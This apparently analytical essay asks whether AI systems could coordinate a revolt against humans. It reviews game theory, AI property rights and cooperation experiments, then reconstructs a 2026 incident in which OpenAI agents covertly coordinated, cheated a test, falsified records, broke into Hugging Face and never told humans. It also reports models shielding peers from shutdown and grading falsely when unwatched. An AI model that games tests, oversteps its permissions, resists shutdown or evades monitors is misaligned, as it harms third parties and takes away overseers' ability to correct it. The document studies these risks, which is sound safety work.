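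Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be unusually common between humans and AI. Nobody can translate a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Humans may also refuse to believe that AI systems could fight one, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%.

The growing strength of AI systems also creates a commitment problem. Some of the issues that humans and AIs would most want to settle make it worse, because accepting an off switch weakens an AI and gaining the right to improve itself strengthens it. Goldstein sees no easy compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI.

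A war could also be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. This might make borders clearer, but it would also give AI systems from many companies a place to organise and a common cause, which is what diverse designs are meant to prevent.

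### Giving AI systems something to lose

Barnett, who had doubted that AI systems would stage a coup, defended AI rights in a later online discussion. He considered a roughly human-level AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole or fought, it would run a large risk of being deactivated, and then it couldn't make any. If it could own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips. He concluded that most misaligned systems, whatever they wanted, would do better by trading than by rebelling.

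A critic answered that the AI would do better still if it could own property and also commit crimes undetected. Whatever the law forbids, some systems will gain by secretly doing it. The critic thought human societies stay peaceful largely because nearly everyone wants the approval of people they respect, so a few ruthless people face a majority who will punish them even when doing so hurts the majority too. If most AI systems had no such feelings, people would have to ask who was watching the police and the judges. Barnett thought instead that people had learned to respect property and contracts because those customs worked, and that AI systems in similar situations would learn the same.

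Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems would have a reason to protect human property even when humans have nothing left to sell. If a group of AI systems took everything humans owned, each member would have to wonder whether it was next. Assadi compares humans to the people of Alaska, who own about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all, and Alaska couldn't stop them. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse.

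Assadi admits that this would not restrain a single AI far ahead of the others, or a group that coordinated so well that it no longer needed property law. The essay puts the chance that AI software will improve itself explosively on a fixed supply of chips at 5–10%. That estimate predates METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, although Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed.

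The AI systems might also keep property rights for themselves and abolish them only for humans. Assadi asks why they would divide humans from AI systems rather than one mixed group from another, and suggests that denying AI systems rights would make the first division more obvious. There is some historical evidence for both sides. Assadi notes that conquerors have seldom taken everything, and that the United States made its later wars with Native Americans costlier by breaking its treaties with the Cherokee. But white settlers' property stayed secure while they took Native land. A society can evidently rob outsiders for generations without its members fearing for their own property, provided everyone can tell who the outsiders are.

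We can calculate how much property would deter an AI from joining a revolt. Suppose it already has wealth *H*, would have *W* if the revolt succeeded, and would lose everything if the revolt failed. Joining raises its expected wealth only if the chance of success is greater than *H*/*W*. An AI with nothing can expect to gain from any revolt that has a chance of success, while one that already has 60% of what it would have after a successful revolt needs a chance above 60%.

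If systems that stay out of a revolt keep their property whether or not it succeeds, *H*/*W* plays the same role as *c*, the loss from a failed attack, in the regime-change game. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 would limit independent AI systems to overthrowing regimes with strengths of up to 0.4, instead of 0.8. The increase would make no difference to a bloc of copies certain to attack together. Property rights therefore work best against AI systems that already have trouble coordinating.

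It also works best when AI systems own a lot. If they lawfully came to hold most of the world's wealth, as Barnett expected, a revolt would gain them little. Humans would be safer from a violent takeover but would have given up most of their economic power.

### Whether rights would make a revolt more dangerous

An AI that can own property can also buy what it needs for a revolt. It would not need a human ally to rent the kind of headquarters Karnofsky described, and it could use contracts to hire people and other AI systems openly. Goldstein describes how large AI corporations might come to protect the interests of AI systems and control enough resources to rival states.

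Suppose an AI without rights owns nothing and has a 1% chance of overthrowing humans. Rights let it earn a tenth of *W*, the value of what it could win by force, but the servers it buys and the allies it hires raise its chance to 15%. Revolting is still worth more to it than keeping its property, since 0.15*W* is greater than 0.1*W*, and the revolt is now fifteen times as likely to succeed. Rights would have prevented the revolt if they had raised its chance to less than 10%.

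Salib and Goldstein think the worry that AI systems will use their rights to gain power is less serious than it looks. They argue that when rights would change an AI's behaviour, the expected effect is good. Rights would also make punishment possible, because a court could take away an AI's money and contracts. That threat could deter systems still weak enough for courts to enforce orders against them.

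AI systems would also need to trust the courts. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that they currently have no recourse when humans break an agreement. A company could let an AI earn a fortune and then retrain it to give the money back. Assadi hopes that companies will train AI systems to want to repay the cost of creating them, since this would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. But a company that can do this could probably also train the systems to hand over everything they earn.

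*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes to prevent a joint revolt by giving each AI permanent ownership of its own parameters and the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another. However, humans could no longer correct a misaligned system by retraining it, or shut it down by taking away its computers. If humans kept those powers, an AI's property would depend on its developer's good will, and the AI would have less to lose by revolting.

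## Experiments on cooperation among AI agents

AI agents now often work in groups, so researchers can test premise 5, that AI systems will face the same obstacles to working together as people do. Most experiments measure whether agents can coordinate. Very few test whether agents would use that ability against humans, and success in a cooperative game is not evidence that they would. It also matters whether a study used copies of one model or several different models, since agreement may be harder between different models.

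### Free riding and trust

Economists study free riding with public-goods games. In the version that Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave to language models, two players receive 10 points in each of 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players split it evenly. A player who contributes C points when the total contribution is T ends the round with

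10 − C + 1.6T/2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point they contribute, so a selfish player keeps everything. But if both contribute everything, they get 16 points each, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

This calculation would change if the players' choices were correlated. A player certain that its partner would contribute the same amount would get back 1.6 points for each point it put in. Long and Teplica partly tested whether models reason this way by telling them that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. The second claim was false in the two-player games, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

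The models' contributions changed by up to about four points a round, but not in a consistent direction. Models instructed to put the common good first mostly gave less when told they were playing themselves, while models instructed to be selfish mostly gave more. Llama 4 fitted neither pattern. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasoning, the differences shrank, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 generally gave less when told they were playing themselves.

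They also ran games among four real copies of each model. Sonnet 4, when told to serve the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more if it knew its partners were copies. Selfish copies of Llama 4 gave less when they knew, and GPT-4o showed no statistically significant change. These models evidently did not treat a copy as a reliable partner, which supports premise 5. However, they are old by late-2026 standards, and sharing a model name is only weak evidence that another player will make the same decision.

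Better reasoning may even increase free riding. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven agents played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, they chose between a group whose members could punish one another and a group without punishment. According to Long and Teplica's summary, models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often free rode, while models without this step largely cooperated. Tullock's citizen similarly calculates that staying home is the better choice, though agents with a shared goal would have less reason to free ride.

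Models have done better when they deal with the same partner many times. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Mukul Singh (2025) entered language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 well-known strategies, and they scored about as well as the best of these. The models tended to cooperate at first, retaliate against betrayal and then forgive it, and they detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds. These behaviors are useful in a long partnership, but AI systems attempting a takeover may have only one chance to find out whether they can trust each other.

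Models also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between models from different companies and between generations of models. An alliance of rival models might therefore include some members much more willing to cooperate than others.

### Choosing the same thing without communicating

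Copies of a model are much better than people at making the same choice independently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or avoid matching it. The table gives the share of pairs that chose the same answer.

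| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The models changed their answers when they had to match a partner. When asked to name any positive number, they answered 1 about 6% of the time, but this rose to 79% when they had to match. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies but more often than people. With no reason to match, they gave the same answer 36% of the time.

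Rebels who cannot talk safely have to guess when and where the others will act, and these results suggest that AI systems would find this easier than people do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that different choices may stand out to models than to humans, so AI systems might find each other more easily than they find human partners. But agreeing on a number, unlike joining a takeover, carries no risk and breaks no rule.

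*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies would also coordinate to break a rule. The game imitates a public wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Each copy takes a four-question quiz but has only two of the answers in its notes. It can read or write on a shared wiki, but the wiki has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's answer only by guessing the exact page title. The instructions forbid sharing answers and do not mention that the other players are copies.

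Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy without an answer gave the correct one after reading another copy's page. Averaged over five models, this rate rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. More copies help because a copy needs to find only one page with the answer. If each of *h* copies that know the answer has an independent chance *p* of posting it under the title a reader tries, the reader finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*. With *p* at 10%, eight such copies give the reader a 57% chance. Real swarms improved more slowly than this formula implies, presumably because some readers tried titles that hardly any other copy would choose.

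In this game, the size of the group was an advantage, unlike in a plot that depends on everyone's silence.

The largest groups did better than the behaviour of pairs predicted, partly because agents responded to what others had done. When Tan and colleagues showed pairs of Gemma 3 27B copies a page from a game played by 64 copies of the same model, the share of copies that posted an answer rose from 20% to 63%. Kuran and Granovetter described a similar effect in human crowds.

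Mixing models made coordination harder. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma 64% of the time, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy matched only 5.4% of the time. In a large group with equal numbers of each, two random copies would match with probability

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.054 + 0.25 × 0.64 ≈ 0.26

The average for the two models alone is 0.47. In games with four copies of each model, the readers did about as well as they did in a group of just the four copies of their own model. This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that diversity disrupts collusion, at least when agents cannot talk.

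The study also separates the ability to coordinate from the willingness to do so. With the rule in force, 16 copies of Gemma still obtained missing answers in 73% of cases, but copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When Tan and colleagues removed the rule, the Opus copies settled on one page title and succeeded 55% of the time, so they had been able to coordinate all along. More capable models did not generally break the rule more often, but Tan and colleagues tested large groups only with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the best models of late 2026.

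### Dividing up the work

A revolt also needs agents to do different things at the same time, and being alike makes this harder. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had 16 agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round. Server A could process six and server B two, but the agents could not consult one another. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the servers completed min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2) jobs.

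The agents could complete at most eight jobs, for example with seven agents at A and two at B. But after learning that A had just processed a job, all nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A, leaving B idle and completing only six jobs. This happened in all 24 trials in which the agents also knew how A could recover from a failure. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number helped the group spread out, even without instructions for using the numbers.

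Agents also struggled to be the first to try a server that had recovered. Server A had been broken, and a delayed report still listed it as unavailable after it was working again. In a controlled test, agents made 1,152 decisions without a description of how A might recover, and none of them tried it. When they were given a 69-word description and a more detailed status report, 99% of the Haiku agents tried A. Copies of a model can therefore all miss an opportunity or all rush to it at once. Plotting AIs that could exchange messages might avoid this by assigning tasks, but overseers could find those messages.

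Newer models are much better at working with partners they have not met. Early in this research, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggled even with simple tasks, largely because they reasoned poorly about what their partners believed. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported very different results from later models. Each model wrote a program for a cooperative game, tested the program only against copies of itself and revised it. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs.

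On one kitchen layout in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, a standard learning program scored 172 with the partner it had trained with but only 36 with one from another training run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196, respectively. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by models from different families were also compatible. Unfamiliarity may therefore be a temporary obstacle to cooperation. However, the players shared a goal, so the experiment did not test whether a partner would keep an agreement it could gain by breaking.

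### Price collusion

Each competing seller gains by undercutting the others, but all do better if prices stay high. Simple learning programs can keep prices high without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which such programs learned to raise prices, punish a rival that cut its price, and then return to the high price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language models have done the same under a variety of instructions and may do so faster. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for high prices that arise without anyone designing the software to collude.

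Numbers matter more here than in the wiki game. Suppose *n* firms share a profit of 1 in each round. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If each round has probability δ of leading to another, continuing to share is worth 1/(*n*(1 − δ)), so no firm gains by undercutting if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms need δ to be at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, while ten need 0.9. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that laboratory experiments with people also found collusion harder with more firms, and that most research on pricing programs concerns markets with only two. Collusion may also require both competitors to use the software. In places in Germany with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

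Real markets also contain firms with different models, instructions and information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* raises the possibility that these differences would break up collusion. Premise 5 therefore looks fairly strong for large groups of separate sellers, and weaker for two or three. But collusion between pricing agents is poor evidence that they would be disloyal to their owners, because high prices hurt customers and earn the owners more money.

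### How cheating spreads

In the largest set of experiments on rule-breaking in groups of agents, it spread very easily. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

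Most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and marked each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also followed their teammates, though less uniformly.

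| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

In Granovetter's terms, most of these agents had very low thresholds, since a single example was enough to get them to cheat. Even without a planted ringleader, 33% of agents cheated in the first round of one experiment, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

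That sentence makes the results less alarming as evidence about whether AI agents would revolt. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for cheating, so they may have thought they were following the real rules. An uprising would not normally have official approval, though plotters might fake it, as coup leaders do in radio broadcasts.

Approval explained only part of the cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated. The examples may have shown them a method they hadn't worked out themselves. Catching a bad plan is therefore not enough to keep other agents from following it if they can still read it.

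Vaid's experiments also support the sceptics' hope that honest agents would break up a plot. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to two. But if the cheat had already been accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid also mentions a study by Paglieri and others in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no way to stop it from spreading.

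Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's example would spread. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Without warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%.

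The habit was much weaker without memory of the conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Frequent restarts may therefore be a useful safeguard, although they would make agents worse at long projects.

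Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A few such agents in a mixed group could warn the others, which is another argument for diversity. But relying on a company's reputation would be unwise, since Vaid notes that another study found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and cheating on them carried little risk for the agent.

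### Why teams of agents fail

Agents often have trouble working together even when nobody asks them to break a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies, in which one managed eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000.

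The goals were incompatible. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would still cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many sick patients to leave untreated to save money.

Teams usually gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So the size of the gap did not depend simply on how capable the model was.

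Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The exact share is uncertain because another Claude model judged the transcripts, and the evidence was weaker for the news task.

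Diffusion of responsibility would hinder a revolt, because agents that stay within their assigned tasks are unlikely to take charge of a dangerous project. But it would also hinder the defence against one, because an agent that notices a plot outside its own task may assume that another agent will report it. The chance that each agent informs, *q* in the calculation of whether a plot stays secret, could therefore fall as the group grows.

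Similar passivity appears when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios. In one environment, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64%. As teams grew from four to 16 members, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

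Other teams failed because agents interfered with each other. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. This looks more like the divided loyalties Paulson expected than like solidarity among AI systems. But the interference sometimes improved the total result by freeing resources for more valuable jobs.

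These failures support premise 5 for current agents, but many were easy to correct. Srinivasan and colleagues mostly closed the gap by making one agent responsible for safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Paliskara and colleagues found that a leader with clear priorities let teams of four and eight agents outperform the single agent. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

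Large groups of agents can also make progress on very hard tasks. Chirra and colleagues mention a recent breakthrough in which about 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People presumably set that goal and built the system to pursue it. Agents plotting a takeover would have to create their own leaders and procedures, but the experiments suggest that even one capable organiser could make a considerable difference.

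### Protecting other AI systems from shutdown

The most direct evidence about AI models' willingness to cooperate comes from tests of whether they will disobey humans to save another AI. Researchers at two University of California campuses placed models in a fictional company where carrying out an order would shut down a "peer" AI. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a version in which the company, OpenBrain, told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Nobody told the models to protect the peer or offered them anything for doing so.

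*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models tested sometimes protected another model from being shut down. The eight came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, so the behavior wasn't specific to one company's training. Some introduced deliberate errors into their answers or disabled the shutdown process, and some copied the other model's parameters to another machine. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that models grading a peer inflated its scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. Some graded accurately when they thought humans were watching but changed the scores when they thought no one was.

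This is evidence against the idea that AI systems would help one another only after negotiating a deal, but it doesn't show that they would join a revolt. Saving one system from deletion is a much smaller act than taking power, and the models may have been reluctant to delete anything valuable, or may have been imitating stories about loyal robots. Testing whether they also disobey orders to destroy an irreplaceable database could help distinguish these explanations. How often each model disobeyed also matters, since disobedience in one trial out of a hundred poses a different danger from disobedience in most trials.

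The results are more immediately worrying for schemes that use AI systems to police each other. Such schemes need an AI to report a peer even when the report will lead to the peer's shutdown, and these models sometimes lied in that situation. Overseers could reduce the danger by hiding the consequences of a bad grade from the grader, or by having humans recheck a random sample of grades without warning.

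## How about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to send one another messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The incident lasted for days, and nobody had set it up to study cooperation.

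*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How the agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its creators estimate that in 30–40% of the programs the flaw can't be used this way, which unintentionally makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to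 be discussed as one that had been solved.

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. They all installed software from the same internal server, where some noticed traces of the others. On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible. It wrote a request for ideas as a folder name on the server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

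Human rebels often fail because nobody wants to go first, but this agent risked very little by going first because it was asking for help rather than proposing a revolt, and it already expected to fail its task. Other agents had started a less popular message board about five hours earlier, so the agents would probably have found one another without PHASEONE10841.

Within an hour, one agent had suggested a way to work out the flag for any task, and another soon confirmed that it worked. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra puts the total time at under four hours. The agents could then have submitted their flags and passed. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

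The agents spent the next few days trying to get past this imaginary scorer. Some tried to swap the impossible programs for easier ones, and others looked for clues about how the scoring worked. They also falsified parts of the records of their actions, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took private data. Most of them were looking for information about the scorer. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

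### Leadership

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor decided early on to delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were running the attack on Hugging Face. The agents it chose often passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

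So the group had leaders, but no single agent was in command. The successor seems to have gained its influence from its large budget, its predecessor's notes and its readiness to hand out work. Its predecessor had chosen it to take over, but the successor had no obvious way to punish agents that ignored it. If overseers had found and stopped it on July 9, they would have slowed the research, but the attack two days later had at least eleven important coordinators of its own.

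The agents' assignments also explain little of why they joined that attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the hour when the most agents joined. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
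| Gain shared tools or passwords | 66 |
| See what might turn up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Restart or replace the test program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. But if they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to find something useful. The coordinators mostly had to keep willing helpers from getting in each other's way, unlike a coup leader, who has to persuade officers that they will be on the winning side.

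### Trust

Within days, the agents developed a few rules for sharing files, passwords and computers. An agent could post a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone, or name an "owner" for a shared resource. Before doing something risky, it could announce its plan and wait to see whether anyone vetoed it.

In one case, a small team of agents had stored a replacement for one of the test programs, and only the agent that owned the file had permission to change it. The file disappeared while the owner was not responding. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back, thanked it and promised not to interfere.

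Vetoes sometimes worked too. An agent that wanted access to a private dataset asked the board for consent to email the researcher who owned it. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents followed this rule against deceiving a stranger by email even though many of them were working on a break-in or would soon join it.

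On July 13, an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name by mistake. Anyone could post on the board under any name, so some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published a number, its public key, and kept a matching private key secret. It signed each message with the private key, and others could check the signature with the public key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages.

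A signature proves that a message came from whoever first claimed the name, but not that the sender is honest or will keep a promise. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agents solved a much easier problem than two AI systems would face if they planned to divide the world between them. The agents had to believe one another's reports and respect one another's files for a few days, but they did not have to trust an ally that would be stronger afterwards.

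The agents also understood one another easily, even though their messages had to be short and many were strings of abbreviations that the investigators could hardly interpret. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could fill in the gaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Human conspirators writing this tersely would probably misunderstand each other much more often.

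### Free riding and sacrifice

The investigators did not notice any agents free riding, though an agent could have read everyone else's discoveries and worked only on its own task. Agents preferred work that might help their own task, and a few did only that, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades, such as two agents agreeing to watch over each other's files, were rare.

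Agents gave up less by sharing than in the public-goods games, because one agent's success on the test did not reduce another's chances. But some agents took risks for the group. Certain experiments on the scorer could produce results only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so the agent that did the experiment would never see the results, and a mistake could make it fail its task.

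Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Many volunteers also thought they were "poisoned", meaning they had already seen the flag other agents had worked out and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One poisoned agent with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run early until others urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

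This sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing and gives it up for an experiment that raises 300 other agents' chances by 0.1 percentage points each. Together, the others gain 0.3 expected passes, while the volunteer loses 0.02. It should volunteer if it cares about another agent's success even one-fifteenth as much as its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to care more about another agent's success than its own.

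The agent that first proposed these experiments seems to have made a similar calculation. It had inspired several others to try them, but when its own turn came, it put the risk of spoiling its submission at more than 10%. It thought the result would help only if the existing cheat failed, which it considered unlikely, and it removed its experiment minutes before submitting. Another agent promised to take part in a different risky experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. It apparently went ahead after a coordinator reminded it that it was poisoned and that the information could help hundreds of others.

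Cotra told Patel that the agents would take a loss to bring the others a large benefit but not a small one. Even this limited generosity is a problem for the sceptics, because Tullock's argument against revolution assumes that people consider only what they stand to gain themselves. Agents might not be so generous if each had a good chance of succeeding alone.

### Dissent and silence

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that a person who did the same would have committed a serious felony. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly.

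Participation was about 20% until an agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, then rose steeply within hours. Newcomers who reached the board during the attack joined very quickly. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". This resembles the cascades that Granovetter and Kuran described. It also resembles Vaid's experiments, in which most agents copied a cheat after seeing it succeed.

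At least one agent refused on the grounds that the activity was malicious. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's computers but kept using stolen passwords. Otherwise, ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did.

No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not part of their task, and some thought they had nobody to tell. Others took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as the proper authority. Cotra notes that the agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email.

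Patel admitted in the interview that he had expected any such conspiracy to collapse as soon as one member reported it. If the 1,200 members had decided independently, their silence would be good evidence that fewer than one in 400 was willing to inform. But nearly all of them were copies of one model with similar instructions, so their silence is much weaker evidence.

The agents on the board were also a selected group. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never found it, and those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat, so we can't infer that 90% of all the agents would have joined an attack. But plotters don't need to be representative of all agents if those most willing to break rules are also the most likely to find each other.

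### Why OpenAI did not stop them

The agents did little to hide from people. Their messages were on OpenAI's server, and they often reasoned explicitly about cheating. They tried to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans. In one of the clearest cases, an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to malicious code it had submitted to Hugging Face.

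The agents remained undetected mainly because nobody was looking closely. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, during an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using the same server as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents overloaded the server on July 4. OpenAI replaced it, which also erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was.

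OpenAI noticed the later activity on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's account that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In regime-change game terms, the agents faced a weak regime. They also had little to lose, since an agent with an impossible task expected to fail anyway. The theory predicts that an attack under those conditions will succeed even if the attackers coordinate poorly.

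### Where coordination broke down

The agents often coordinated poorly. The main coordinator complained that they were duplicating too much work. Another agent noted that many others were ignoring a hold. One found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its hold, and couldn't tell whether this was careless or malicious. Another announced a risky plan, gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered in time.

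False theories spread easily. The agents' computers sometimes crashed and restarted in waves, and some agents hoped a restart would load an easier program. After two large waves, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but the wave didn't come. Earlier, an agent had agreed to try to force a restart and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.

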